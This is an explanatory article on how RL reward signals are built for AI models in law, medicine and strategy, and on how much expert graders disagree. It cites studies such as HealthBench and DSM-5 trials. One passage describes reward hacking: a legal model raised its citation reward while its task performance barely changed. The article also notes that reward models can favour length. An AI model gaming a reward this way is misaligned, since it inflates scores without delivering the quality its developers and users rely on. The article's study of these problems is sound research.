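# Training signals for AI in law, medicine and strategy, where experts disagree

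## Why law, medicine and strategy offer no clean reward

Reinforcement learning trains a computer model by scoring what it does. A language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, writes several answers to a question. Each answer gets a numerical score, called the *reward*, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. The model being trained is called the *policy*, meaning a rule that assigns a probability to every possible answer. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes developers repeating this cycle hundreds or thousands of times over the same questions.

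Since late 2024 the method has brought large gains in mathematics and programming, where a program can check whether an answer is right. No program can do this for most of the questions that people bring to lawyers, doctors or strategy consultants. The score must come instead from specialists, who often disagree, or from outcomes, which arrive late and depend a good deal on luck.

### How a reward changes a model

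Developers usually write the goal of training as

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\; y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big]\;-\;\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

Here x is a question from the training set D, y is an answer that the policy π produces, and r(x, y) is the reward for that answer, so the first term is the average reward. The second term penalises the policy for moving away from π_ref, the model as it stood when this stage of training began. The distance is measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average of log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) over the answers the policy produces. It is zero when the two models behave identically, and it grows as the policy more often produces answers that were rare under the starting model.

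The constant β sets the price of moving away. With a large β the policy stays close to its starting point and gives up some reward, and with a small β it chases reward wherever the reward leads. The objective has an exact solution, which Lambert derives:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

Suppose the starting model is equally likely to write either of two answers, and one scores 1 and the other 0. The ideal policy writes the higher-scoring answer about 2.7 times as often as the other at β = 1, and about 22,000 times as often at β = 0.1. These ratios are the same if the grader gave the extra point by mistake.

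Real training only approximates this solution. A common algorithm is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. GRPO samples a group of answers to each question and gets a reward for each answer. It then subtracts the group's mean reward from each reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. Training makes answers with positive scores more likely and those with negative scores less likely. For example, four answers with rewards of 1, 1, 0 and 0 get adjusted scores of +1, +1, −1 and −1. If all four earn the same reward, the model learns nothing from the question.

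This procedure requires scoring a large number of answers. *DeepSeekMath* used a set of about 144,000 questions and drew 64 answers to each, with β set to 0.04. One pass over that set therefore requires about 9.2 million scores.

### Answer keys and human choices

In mathematics and code, a program can supply those scores. Lambert gives the example of summing the prime numbers below 20. A short script extracts the final number from the model's answer, compares it with 77, and returns 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. For code, the script runs the model's function on inputs with known outputs. Rewards computed this way are called *verifiable rewards*.

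Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, is the older method, and it handles questions that have no answer key. People read two answers to the same prompt and choose the better one. Developers then train a second model, the *reward model*, to predict those choices, and the reward model scores the answers that no person will ever read. The usual recipe assumes that the chance of a grader preferring answer y₁ to answer y₂ depends only on their scores:

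$$P(y_1 \succ y_2)=\frac{e^{r(y_1)}}{e^{r(y_1)}+e^{r(y_2)}}$$

Training sets the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, so a wide gap between two scores predicts that a large majority of raters would choose the higher-scored option.

Nothing in that formula measures whether an answer is right. The reward model's output is a *proxy reward*, a number that stands in for the quality people want, and it can reward the wrong things. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, point to reward models that learn to favour an answer's length or formatting, or that reproduce the biases of the people who compared the answers. Lambert reports that many teams training reasoning models on verifiable rewards have dropped the divergence penalty (setting β to zero), in part because those rewards are harder to over-optimise. Teams training on human preferences have much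 less reason to think this is safe.

### What a clean reward requires

Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, proposes that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it. Wei considers a task easy to verify when everyone agrees on what a good solution is, a check takes seconds, many checks can run at once, the check tracks quality closely, and solutions can be ranked by how good they are. Most benchmarks lack the last property, but models have mastered them anyway. For professional work, the main requirements are a fixed target, a check that takes little effort, prompt feedback, and resistance to gaming, which Wei's list only partly covers.

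Gaming is a separate problem because a check can track quality well across ordinary answers but stop doing so once a model is trained to maximize its score. *Reward hacking* means raising the score without improving the quality it is meant to measure. *Towards Better Legal Reasoning LLMs* (2026) gives a clear example, in which training included a reward for citing authentic statutes. Under ordinary GRPO, the citation reward rose from 0.542 to 0.934, while the score on the legal tasks went from 0.667 to 0.669.

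Any substitute for expert judgement carries this risk, but each of the three fields also has its own difficulty, which is easiest to see in a single task.

A CT scan shows a small clot in one of the outermost branches of the lung's arteries and no clots elsewhere. Doctors call this isolated subsegmental pulmonary embolism. Anticoagulant drugs lower the chance of another clot but raise the chance of serious bleeding. *Characteristics, management, and outcomes of segmental and subsegmental pulmonary embolism* contrasts two guidelines on whether to prescribe them. The European Society of Cardiology's 2019 guideline generally supports treating a confirmed embolism but acknowledges uncertainty about clots like this one. The American College of Chest Physicians' 2021 guideline recommends monitoring without treatment for carefully selected low-risk patients.

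The question probably has an answer, at least for the average patient, but there is no quick way to check it because finding it takes a randomised trial. *Stopping anticoagulation for isolated or incidental subsegmental pulmonary embolism* describes a British trial that closed early because it could not recruit enough patients. Another trial, *Clinical Surveillance vs. Anticoagulation for Low-risk Patients With Isolated Subsegmental Pulmonary Embolism*, began in May 2020 and was still recruiting in May 2026.

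Individual outcomes are a poor substitute. Craciun, Avram and colleagues (2026), in *Integrated management of acute pulmonary embolism and the post-pulmonary embolism syndrome*, cite a study of 266 such patients who went without anticoagulants, of whom 3.1% had another clot within 90 days. A reward based on each patient's outcome would therefore be positive about 97% of the time when the drug was withheld. It would also be positive for nearly every patient who took the drug and did not bleed. Telling the two policies apart would require data from a great many patients.

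United States sentencing guidelines prescribe harsher sentences for a defendant with two earlier felony convictions for a "controlled substance offense", but they do not define "controlled substance". Courts disagree about whether state convictions count when the state bans the drug but federal law does not. The Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Court Watcher* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the federal appeals court for the First Circuit ruled that they do not, as the Second, Fifth and Ninth Circuits had before it. Seven other circuits accept either the state or the federal definition, so a conviction that does not count in Boston can count in Chicago.

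The correct answer therefore depends on the court. People writing training questions can settle it for a defendant in Boston by naming the court, but this doesn't help a lawyer whose court has not ruled or one who hopes to take the issue to the Supreme Court. Such splits are not unusual. The Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Court of Appeals* lists 97 splits between circuits that arose or deepened in 2025 and remained in place when it was published.

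Some researchers still hope to give law an answer key. *Closing the Loop* (2026) proposes to translate legal rules into formal code and train a model on the results from a program that checks the translation, using test cases drawn from legal commentary and worked examples. This looks promising for rules whose application nobody disputes. But on the sentencing question, whoever wrote the tests would have to side with one group of circuits or the other, and the reward would measure agreement with that choice.

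When a maker of kitchen equipment asks whether to open in Brazil next year, reading the advice takes minutes, but learning how it turned out takes years. Wei makes the same point about diets, which are easy to invent but slow to evaluate. The eventual profits or losses also reflect exchange rates, a rival's mistakes and the local manager's talent. GRPO compares dozens of answers to one question, but the company can act on only one and never learns how the others would have turned out.

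With no automatic check, developers turn to specialists, whose time is limited. At ten minutes an answer, scoring one pass of the size *DeepSeekMath* used would take about 1.5 million hours. *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026), which deals with financial services, starts from this shortage. The obvious way to save expert time is to train a reward model on a small number of expert comparisons, but this has had problems in law. *LegalRewardBench* (2026), a benchmark built mainly on Chinese legal tasks, found that existing purpose-trained reward models transferred less reliably to legal work than strong general-purpose models did.

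A general-purpose model can also do the grading directly, as a *model judge*. Developers usually check how good the judge is by comparing it with a stronger one. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) makes this comparison but cautions that two judges that agree may both be wrong.

### Why competent graders differ

Money can ease the shortage of expert time, but disagreement is harder to deal with because the same split vote can have quite different causes. The case of the patient with the small clot illustrates all of these causes.

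Experts may disagree because one of them has made a mistake. Small defects on these scans can easily be artefacts, so one radiologist may see a clot where there is only a blur. The remedy is quality control: a second reading, better instructions, and less weight on graders who keep getting clear cases wrong. Craciun and colleagues want an expert to confirm the defect before anyone considers leaving it untreated.

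Experts may also disagree because one of them lacks a fact. A doctor who knows that ultrasound found no clot in the patient's legs has better grounds for watchful waiting than a doctor who has not seen the result. Both doctors need the same file. More careful grading will not help, since each may have reasoned well from the information they had. Sometimes the model being trained should obtain the missing information itself. *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Clinical Agents* (2026) observes that a correct decision about medication may depend on whether the model first checked kidney function, allergies and other drugs.

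Disagreement caused by mistakes or missing facts is *reducible*: it shrinks when graders get clearer instructions or more information. The disagreement that remains is *irreducible*. Two cardiologists can agree on the scan, the ultrasound and every published study and still disagree, because the studies offer limited evidence and because they weigh the risk of a bleed against the risk of a clot differently. A finished trial would narrow the dispute about evidence, but it would not settle how much bleeding risk is worth accepting for a patient.

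The remedies above do harm when applied to this kind of disagreement. Training the graders until they agree would produce a consistent reward, but the model would learn the graders' house opinion as if it were established medicine. Someone has to decide instead whether the model should pick a side on an open question, report the division or ask the patient what matters most. No one can tell from a vote count alone which kind of disagreement produced it. Lambert lists among the field's open questions whether developers should treat disagreement between annotators as noise or signal.

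### Five litigators and two memos

An invented case will help compare the remedies. A model has written two memos for a company facing a lawsuit. Memo A advises the company to settle, and Memo B advises it to go to trial. Five experienced litigators read both, and three prefer A.

The same three-to-two vote among five litigators could have different causes. The two who prefer B may have overlooked a filing deadline that rules out the company's best defence, in which case pointing it out should change their votes. Or they may have worked with a key witness and know how well that witness does under cross-examination, and telling the other three might change the majority's view. Or all five may know the same things, but the case depends on a point that the courts have not settled, and they disagree about how much risk a client in this position should take.

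Training nonetheless needs a number for each memo. The share of votes is a natural choice, 0.6 for A and 0.4 for B. In a GRPO group where half the answers resemble A and half resemble B, these rewards have a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.1, so the adjusted scores are +1 and −1. If all five litigators had preferred A, the rewards would have been 1 and 0, with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5, and the adjusted scores would again have been +1 and −1. In such a group, a bare majority therefore pushes the policy towards settlement exactly as hard as a unanimous panel does. The margin would affect the adjusted scores if the group also contained plainly bad memos, which would spread the rewards out.

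## How much experts disagree, and about what

Specialists given the same case often disagree, as the five litigators did. Psychiatrists reading identical case notes choose the same diagnosis about half the time, and doctors checking AI health advice against a written criterion disagree on more than a fifth of the answers. Anyone turning such judgments into training rewards needs to know how much disagreement would remain even with more graders and better questions.

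### Agreement beyond chance

The simplest measure of *inter-rater agreement* is the percentage of cases in which two graders give the same verdict. This percentage is high whenever one verdict is much more common than the other. Two doctors who each approved 95% of answers at random would agree about 90% of the time.

Cohen's kappa, which Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, corrects for this:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

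Here p_o is the observed rate of agreement, and p_e is the rate expected if each grader gave verdicts at random but kept the same overall approval rate. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance.

Suppose two doctors check 100 AI-written answers for safety. About half the answers in one batch are unsafe, and only a few in the other are.

| | Mixed batch | Mostly safe batch |
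|---|---|---|
| Both doctors call the answer safe | 45 | 88 |
| Only Doctor A calls it safe | 5 | 5 |
| Only Doctor B calls it safe | 5 | 5 |
| Both call it unsafe | 45 | 2 |
| Percentage agreement | 90% | 90% |
| Agreement expected by chance | 50% | 87% |
| Kappa | 0.80 | 0.23 |

The doctors agree on 90 answers in each batch. But in the mostly safe batch, Doctor A flags seven answers as unsafe, and Doctor B flags only two of those seven. A developer training a model to avoid dangerous advice cares mainly about those flags. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) similarly warns that model judges can match clinicians on most notes and still miss unsafe ones. It recommends looking at the full two-by-two table for each criterion.

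When one verdict is rare, a few disagreements can lower kappa sharply. The words researchers attach to its values are also arbitrary. *Reliability of psychiatric diagnoses in the 21st century* (Boberg, Henriksen and colleagues, 2026) points out that leading psychiatric researchers of the 1970s accepted only values above 0.7 as satisfactory. The team that tested DSM-5, the fifth edition of the American diagnostic manual, called values from 0.40 to 0.59 "good".

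### Level, pattern and occasion noise

Kappa measures how much graders disagree but not where the disagreement comes from. Researchers often describe the sources using terms from *Noise* (2021), a book by Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein. The book uses "noise" to mean unwanted variation in judgments of the same problem.

*Level noise* is a difference in overall severity: one litigator recommends settling more often than her colleagues, whatever the case. *Pattern noise* is a difference in how people respond to particular cases. A litigator who is no more cautious than average may still distrust any case that depends on a single witness. *Occasion noise* is variation within one person, who might prefer Memo B this week and Memo A the week after losing a trial. In symbols,

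$$s_{ij}=q_j+\ell_i+p_{ij}+o_{ij}$$

where s_ij is the score that grader i gives answer j on one occasion, and q_j is the average score that all qualified graders would give that answer. The other terms are the grader's general severity, the grader's particular reaction to this answer, and the variation from one day to the next.

Level noise does little harm to training if one person scores all the answers in a group. GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward, so marking every answer half a point too low doesn't change the adjusted scores. If different people score different answers in the group, the adjusted scores reflect the graders' severity as well as the quality of the answers.

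An organisation can measure noise without knowing any right answers, by having several people judge the same cases independently. The method is therefore useful for open questions, but it can't identify who is wrong. A cardiologist who always worries more about bleeding than about clots adds to pattern noise, even if that view is defensible.

### Physicians grading AI health advice

The most detailed evidence comes from HealthBench, OpenAI's 2025 test of how well models handle conversations about health. According to *Medmarks* (2026), it has 5,000 conversations, and 262 physicians from 60 countries and 26 specialties wrote 48,562 criteria for grading the replies. *ClinConsensus* (2026) adds that a typical conversation has 11 criteria and that models generated most of the conversations. The physicians also agreed on 34 criteria for especially important behaviour, such as sending people to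 emergency care when they need it.

To see how well an automated grader matched human ones, OpenAI had physicians judge whether replies met these shared criteria. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed the resulting 60,896 judgments, made by 186 physicians on 29,511 cases. Each case pairs one reply with one criterion. The physicians split on 22.5% of the cases, so they agreed on 77.5%. Since 77% of all verdicts were "met", two physicians choosing "met" at random at that rate would agree about 65% of the time. The actual agreement therefore gives a kappa of roughly 0.36.

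Borgohain and Mariathas coded each verdict as 1 or 0 and asked how much of the variance they could trace to the physician and how much to the criterion.

The physician's identity accounted for 2.4%, so level noise was small. Removing the votes of seven physicians with unusual grading records lowered the rate of disagreement by only 0.06 percentage points, so dismissing bad graders would not have fixed the problem.

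The criterion accounted for 15.8%, because replies met some criteria much more often than others. It explained only 3.6% to 6.9% of the variation in whether physicians disagreed, depending on the statistical model. This is weak evidence against rewriting criteria in general, because several physicians had already validated these 34. Criteria that one person wrote quickly might do worse.

Borgohain and Mariathas interpret the remaining 81.8% as pattern and occasion noise combined, which is too strong because their model has no term for the individual case. Suppose one reply plainly tells a man with chest pain to call an ambulance, another plainly does not, and every physician marks them accordingly. The physicians agree about both replies, but the difference between their verdicts on the two is still counted in the 81.8%.

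The published figures allow a rough correction. If two verdicts on the same case differ 22.5% of the time, the variance within cases is half that, or about 0.11. The total variance is 0.18, so disagreement about particular cases makes up about 60% of it. The other 22 points or so of the leftover variance come from differences between replies that the physicians agreed on. Disagreement is still the largest component, but it is smaller than the headline figure.

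Borgohain and Mariathas also looked for features that would predict which cases divide physicians, but mostly failed to find any. None of the 300 pairs of medical specialties differed reliably in their rates of disagreement. Physicians disagreed slightly more about criteria that called for a value judgement than about factual ones. A model using the length and wording of the reply and the criterion scored 0.58 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect prediction, and a model using the full text did no better than guessing. Developers therefore have no easy way to identify contentious answers in advance and send only those to a panel.

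Physicians agreed more about clearly good replies than about borderline ones. They split on 38.5% of cases where the reply had passed fewer than half of its checks, and on 1.9% where it had passed nearly all of them. Some of this difference arises because a reply that almost everyone passes leaves little room for a split. After a correction for that, quality explained about 3% of the variation in disagreement. The pattern still matters for training, because a model will produce fewer plainly bad answers as it improves. Graders will then more often compare two reasonable answers, and may have trouble agreeing which is better.

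### Missing facts and medical ambiguity

In a separate exercise, physicians labelled some of the conversations by the kind of uncertainty they contained. Some had no real uncertainty. Others had *reducible* uncertainty, because the user had left out facts or phrased the question ambiguously. In a third group, the only uncertainty was *irreducible*, because medicine has no clear answer.

| Uncertainty in the conversation | Cases | Physicians split | Odds ratio |
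|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2,730 | 13.2% | – |
| Irreducible only | 2,376 | 13.4% | 1.01 |
| Some reducible | 3,420 | 28.0% | 2.55 |

The odds ratio compares the odds of a split with the odds in the group without uncertainty. The odds were about 0.39 (0.28/0.72) for incomplete or unclear questions and about 0.15 for clear ones. Real medical ambiguity made no detectable difference, but its odds ratio has a 95% confidence interval of 0.82 to 1.25, so a modest effect in either direction remains possible.

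Experts can disagree about a reply because the question leaves out facts. For example, a parent might ask what to do about a child's fever without giving the child's age. One physician pictures a newborn and faults the reply for not insisting on an urgent visit, while another pictures a healthy six-year-old and finds the same reply sensible.

The result for medical ambiguity is more surprising. The most likely explanation is that the physicians were judging whether a reply met a written criterion, not choosing a treatment. People can easily agree that a good reply to an open medical question admits the uncertainty. Two cardiologists who would treat the patient with the small lung clot differently can both see whether a reply mentions that the guidelines conflict. They would probably disagree if the criterion were "recommends anticoagulants". The finding therefore suggests that some ways of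 grading an answer avoid irreducible disagreement, not that such disagreement is rare in medicine. The drawback is that this kind of grading rewards the model for describing the dispute rather than for taking a side.

The evidence is also observational, since nobody filled in the missing facts in the incomplete questions and had physicians grade the replies again. The three groups of conversations may differ in other ways, including which criteria the physicians applied. A second set of labels gives some support, since physicians split on 35.3% of cases where the conversation lacked enough context and on 25.8% where it had enough. But 25.8% is still a high rate of disagreement for conversations that other physicians considered complete.

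Borgohain and Mariathas stress that the uncertainty labels explain only 3.4% of the variation in disagreement. That figure measures how well the labels predict which individual cases will split physicians, and it understates what better questions might achieve. Physicians split on about 19% of the labelled cases. If they split on incomplete questions only as often as on clear ones, the overall rate would fall to about 13%, removing roughly three in ten splits. This is a best case because it assumes that missing facts explain the whole difference between incomplete and clear questions.

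HealthBench cannot separate pattern noise from occasion noise. No physician graded the same case twice, and 94% of cases had exactly two graders. When two graders disagree, there is no majority, and the data look the same whether they hold lasting opposed views or one of them was tired.

How much experts agree also depends on the form of the question. Cornelisse, Kousa and colleagues (2026), in *Development and Pilot Evaluation of a Standardized and Accessible Rubric (OMNI)*, had 15 clinicians rate 250 outputs, most of them AI-generated, on ten qualities such as accuracy, safety and empathy. The scale had four steps, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", and clinicians could also mark a quality as not applicable. Across four settings, pairs of clinicians gave exactly the same rating 31% to 53% of the time. When the researchers counted only whether the clinicians approved or disapproved,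 agreement rose to 59% to 80%.

Much of the variation was therefore in how strongly the clinicians approved. A developer who used the four-point scores directly as a reward would be training partly on how readily each clinician chooses the word "strongly". Even so, at least a fifth of the paired ratings differed on the basic verdict or on whether the quality applied. The clinicians had to picture an ideal answer before scoring, and eight of the 15 said they were only "somewhat confident" that they could.

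The other study, *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI*, examines an AI auditor that flagged possible problems in 124 urology consultations. Three academic urologists read the same transcripts under the same guidelines but reached only slight to fair agreement on which flags were meaningful. The auditor's measured accuracy therefore depended on whose judgment the researchers used as the reference. A model trained with rewards from one urologist would have learned somewhat different things from a model rewarded by another.

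### The same slide, the same patient

Medicine has studied disagreement between its own practitioners for much longer, and some of that research fills gaps that HealthBench leaves.

In *Diagnostic concordance among pathologists interpreting breast biopsy specimens*, Elmore, Longton and colleagues (2015) had 115 pathologists each read 60 slides, one per case, and compared their diagnoses with those of a panel of three experts. The pathologists matched the panel 75.3% of the time overall and did best on invasive cancer. Borgohain and Mariathas put the match rate at 48% for atypia, a borderline condition in which cells look abnormal but are not cancerous. All three panel members agreed on only 75% of the cases before discussing them. AHRQ PSNet, a patient-safety site run by the US government, notes that the researchers deliberately chose difficult specimens, so agreement is probably higher in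 everyday practice.

A follow-up study measured occasion noise by showing pathologists slides they had already read. According to the summary in *Photon Absorption Remote Sensing Imaging of Breast Needle Core Biopsies*, after six months pathologists repeated their own diagnosis in 92% of invasive cancers, 84% of cancers still confined to the milk ducts, and 53% of cases with atypia. In the atypia cases, pathologists agreed with their own earlier readings about as often as with the expert panel. Much of the apparent disagreement between pathologists about atypia may therefore come from individual pathologists reading the same slide inconsistently.

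Borgohain and Mariathas infer from this that occasion noise might account for 20% to 40% of their leftover variance. This is a shaky guess, since reading a slide differs from judging a paragraph of advice.

In psychiatry, clinicians tested DSM-5 by interviewing real patients. Seemüller, in *DSM-5: a collection of psychiatrist views*, lists kappas of 0.78 for major neurocognitive disorder (the manual's term for dementia) and 0.67 for post-traumatic stress disorder. Major depression, one of the most common diagnoses in psychiatry, had a kappa of only 0.28, and generalised anxiety disorder 0.20. But a patient may tell two interviewers different things, so these figures reflect differences in information as well as in judgment.

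Boberg and colleagues removed that problem by using written cases. They recruited 1,038 doctors working in psychiatry in 19 countries and randomly assigned each of them two of nine cases, with a list of 30 diagnoses to choose from, though about one in six doctors completed only one case. Any two doctors reading the same case agreed about 55% of the time, compared with 13% expected by chance. Krippendorff's alpha, which has the same scale as kappa but allows many graders who each see only some of the cases, was 0.48. Specialists did not agree significantly more than trainees, and doctors with 15 years of experience did no better than beginners.

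Agreement varied widely around the average. For one patient, 94% of doctors diagnosed bipolar disorder. For another, who had obsessive symptoms along with signs of psychosis, 41% diagnosed obsessive–compulsive disorder and 37% schizophrenia. The doctors' answers clustered on a few diagnoses, apparently according to which symptoms they considered decisive. Random carelessness would have scattered the answers over many diagnoses.

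The doctors disagreed despite having the same facts, so adding context would not have helped much. Some of the disagreement was reducible, though. The classification they were using ranks some disorders above others, so psychotic symptoms should have settled several of the contested cases. Many doctors did not apply that rule, and the researchers had not told them to. Clearer instructions might have produced more agreement on the label, though the rule may not identify the right illness.

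### Judges and underwriters

Comparable research on law concentrates on sentencing. Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein describe a study in which 208 judges recommended sentences for the same 16 invented cases. The judges unanimously recommended prison in only three cases. In one case the average recommendation was 1.1 years, but one judge recommended 15 years. Kahneman and his colleagues think pattern noise usually exceeds level noise, as it did among the HealthBench physicians, but they make an exception for asylum cases, where some judges are much more lenient than others. The finding that differences in severity hardly matter among doctors may therefore not hold for lawyers.

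For business, the closest judgment that has been measured well is insurance underwriting. In *Noise*, Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein describe asking underwriters at one company to set premiums independently for the same five invented customers. The typical gap between two underwriters was 55% of the average of their two premiums. If one quoted $7,250, another might quote $12,750. Executives and underwriters had expected a gap about a fifth as large. *Noise* also cites an analysis of hiring in which two interviewers on the same panel disagreed about the best candidate a quarter of the time.

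Underwriting decisions are narrower and more routine than deciding whether to open in Brazil. An underwriter prices similar risks every week and could in principle learn from the claims, whereas few executives enter enough foreign markets to learn much from the results. Experts are at least somewhat consistent when they grade finished work. On GDPval, OpenAI's test of professional tasks from many occupations, they agreed 71% of the time. Strategists probably agree less than underwriters do, but the underwriting figures can't show how much less.

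### Consequences for a reward

The effect of adding graders follows from the formula for noise. If n different graders score an answer independently, the variance of the error in their average is

$$\frac{\sigma_\ell^2+\sigma_p^2+\sigma_o^2}{n}$$

where the three terms are the variances of level, pattern and occasion noise. If instead one grader scores the answer n times, only the last term shrinks. Paying the same expert for a second look therefore helps with a pathologist's borderline slides but does nothing about a litigator's settled distrust of single witnesses.

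Averaging the ratings of even a few experts makes them much more reliable. A kappa of 0.36 for single HealthBench physicians implies a reliability of about 0.74 for the average of five and 0.92 for the average of twenty, where 1 would mean that a second panel of the same size gave identical averages. *Large Language Models Versus Physicians in Traditional Chinese Medicine* (2026) reports reliabilities between 0.75 and 0.94 for the average of five experts' ratings and describes their scoring as highly reliable. By the same calculation, a developer with only one grader per answer would get a reliability between 0.37 and 0.76. Using five graders for every answer would also raise the earlier estimate of 1.5 million hours of expert time to 7.5 million.

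The average converges on q_j, the profession's mean verdict, which may be wrong. Kaul and Khurshid (2026), in *Position*, object to treating medical opinion as the truth about treatments, partly because scoring a model against experts' opinions cannot show that it has outperformed them. Adding graders makes the reward a better measure of what doctors think, but finding out whether the doctors are right requires evidence about patients.

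Clearer, more complete questions help by changing what the graders judge. The HealthBench figures suggest they might remove up to three in ten disagreements between graders, but they are also less like real questions. Patients leave out details such as their children's ages, and a model trained only on complete questions may not learn to ask for them.

That leaves the 13% of cases on which physicians split even though the question was clear and the medicine settled, and the psychiatric patient for whom two diagnoses received 41% and 37% of the votes. About 210 doctors judged that patient's case, so each percentage has a margin of error of six or seven points. Either diagnosis could be the more popular one among doctors at large, but the division is real. Borgohain and Mariathas recommend showing the same physician the same case twice. If many of these doctors would change their minds, the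 split reflects a hard case and the average is a reasonable reward. If they would repeat their verdicts, the panel contains two lasting schools of thought, and an average reward represents neither of them.

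## What to ask of expert graders

The vote on the two litigation memos doesn't show why the lawyers disagreed. Developers learn the reason only if they design the grading task to collect it, and the design also determines how much each label costs.

### Who grades, and what they see

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) describes one of the most careful designs, which OpenAI used for its test of the same name. Professionals from 44 occupations wrote the tasks. They had at least four years' experience, and 14 on average, and had to pass an interview, a background check and a quiz. OpenAI then recruited more members of each occupation as graders. Each grader read the request and its reference files, ranked two or more unlabelled pieces of work, and explained the ranking in writing.

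Giving every grader the same files removes one source of reducible disagreement. Hiding who produced the work keeps graders from favouring or penalising it because a machine made it. In the study by Patwardhan and colleagues, some clues remained: OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Anthropic's Claude tended to write in the first person, and xAI's Grok occasionally named itself. The researchers left these clues in because removing them would have changed the work under review.

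Graders may need more than the right occupation. A Chicago lawyer could mark down a correct memo about the Boston drug conviction by applying the rule that holds in Chicago. Qualifications are also hard to check when developers hire online. For *CQA-Eval*, Bologna, Pan and colleagues (2025) hired six physicians on the freelance site Upwork at $25 an hour. They verified the physicians' credentials as well as they could, but warn that some may be outdated or false.

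Untrained graders cost less than experts but are a poor substitute for them. *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (2026) compares crowd workers and two model judges with experts who rated the same summaries. On coherence, consistency and relevance, the models' agreement with the experts, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.41 to 0.99 higher than the crowd workers'. A developer who can't afford experts may therefore do better with a model judge than with untrained graders.

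### Scores, comparisons, edits and reference answers

A litigator could give Memo A four points out of five. Scores can show that both memos are bad, which a comparison can't, but they also depend on how each grader uses the scale. In *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), two annotators rated AI-written summaries of court judgments on five-point scales. When they rated how generally a summary stated the legal issue, one gave an average of 4.75 and the other 4.32. Their scores matched 64% of the time and were within one point 93% of the time.

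Comparison avoids this problem, since a strict grader and a lenient one can both prefer Memo A, but it doesn't record the size of the difference. Patwardhan and colleagues took cases in which GPT-5's work had lost to a human professional's and asked other experts to rate how bad it was. About 3% of the ratings were "catastrophic", meaning harmful or dangerously wrong, and another 26% or so were "bad". Nearly half were "acceptable but subpar". In the original comparisons, a dangerous diagnosis and a slightly thin report each counted as one loss.

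Comparisons don't guarantee agreement either. Hirota, Ohkuma and colleagues ran a competition in which AI systems proposed products based on patents (*Overview of PBIG Shared Task at AgentScen 2025*, 2025). They first asked experts which of two proposals was better, but switched to scores because the experts agreed so little. Agreement on the scores was also low for most criteria. Two proposals can have different merits, and neither format specifies how graders should weigh one merit against another.

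Some designs let graders decline to choose. In *Building Benchmarks from the Ground Up* (2025), people assessing health chatbots could answer "not sure" when comparing two replies, and recorded a spoken explanation of each choice. Without a "not sure" option, a grader with no preference has to pick one, and the reward model learns from that pick as if it were a real preference.

Graders can also judge an answer in pieces. Bologna and colleagues had physicians assess answers to 100 patients' questions, either whole or one sentence at a time. Agreement on correctness rose from 0.74 for whole answers to 0.90 for sentences, while agreement on relevance fell from 0.71 to 0.32. A sentence of background may look irrelevant by itself, which would explain the fall.

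The rise in agreement at the sentence level may mean only that nearly every sentence was correct. Bologna and colleagues used Randolph's kappa, which, like percentage agreement, is high whenever one verdict is much more common than the others, and the physicians found very little wrong with individual sentences.

Grading answers sentence by sentence changed which ones looked best. Physicians' answers averaged 0.78 out of 1 for correctness when graders judged them whole, and 0.99 when they judged each sentence. These answers were shorter than the models', and Bologna and colleagues suspect that graders mistook length for quality. If so, rewards based on whole-answer grades would teach a model to write longer answers. But a short answer can also mislead by leaving something out, and graders won't find the omission by checking individual sentences.

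A grader can instead correct the answer. A litigator who deletes a defence that a filing deadline rules out shows exactly where the memo went wrong and how to fix it. But edits mix essential corrections with matters of taste, and the marked-up text doesn't distinguish between them. Editing also keeps the grader close to the model's draft, so someone who would have built the case on a different theory may just tidy the existing one.

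Writing a reference answer from scratch avoids that pull, but it takes much longer. GDPval's professionals needed 404 minutes on average to complete a task, while graders needed 109 to review one. On a contested question, the reference answer also gives only its author's side. If the author favours going to trial, every memo that recommends settling will look wrong.

Reference answers can also be weak. In *CQA-Eval*, graders gave the physicians' answers 0.70 for relevance, compared with 0.91 and 0.94 for the two models' answers. When the graders judged each answer as a whole, they gave the physicians' answers only 0.03 for telling patients about risks. A model rewarded for matching those answers would learn to leave out the risks.

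### Settling disputes

Developers often send a disputed case to another expert. This works when the new expert has better information or more time, but otherwise it just adds a vote. When Patwardhan and colleagues had new experts review cases that GPT-5 had lost to a human, the experts judged GPT-5's work better in about 23% of the ratings. A third opinion would have overturned many of the original verdicts, and a fourth might not have agreed with it.

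If the litigators write down their reasons, the developer can pass on a fact that only one of them mentioned and ask everyone to grade again. Where they differ only over risk, more discussion may produce agreement only because the junior lawyers defer to the senior one. It makes sense to collect independent verdicts first, share any missing facts, collect verdicts again, and keep both sets.

Graders don't need to be forced to settle the remaining disputes. *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026) allowed its ten physicians to abstain and accepted a consensus only when a strict majority of those who didn't abstain agreed. It left ties unresolved and excluded them when measuring how well models matched the consensus. Excluding ties is reasonable for testing a model judge on settled cases, but training only on such cases would teach a model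 nothing about the contested ones.

### What a label costs

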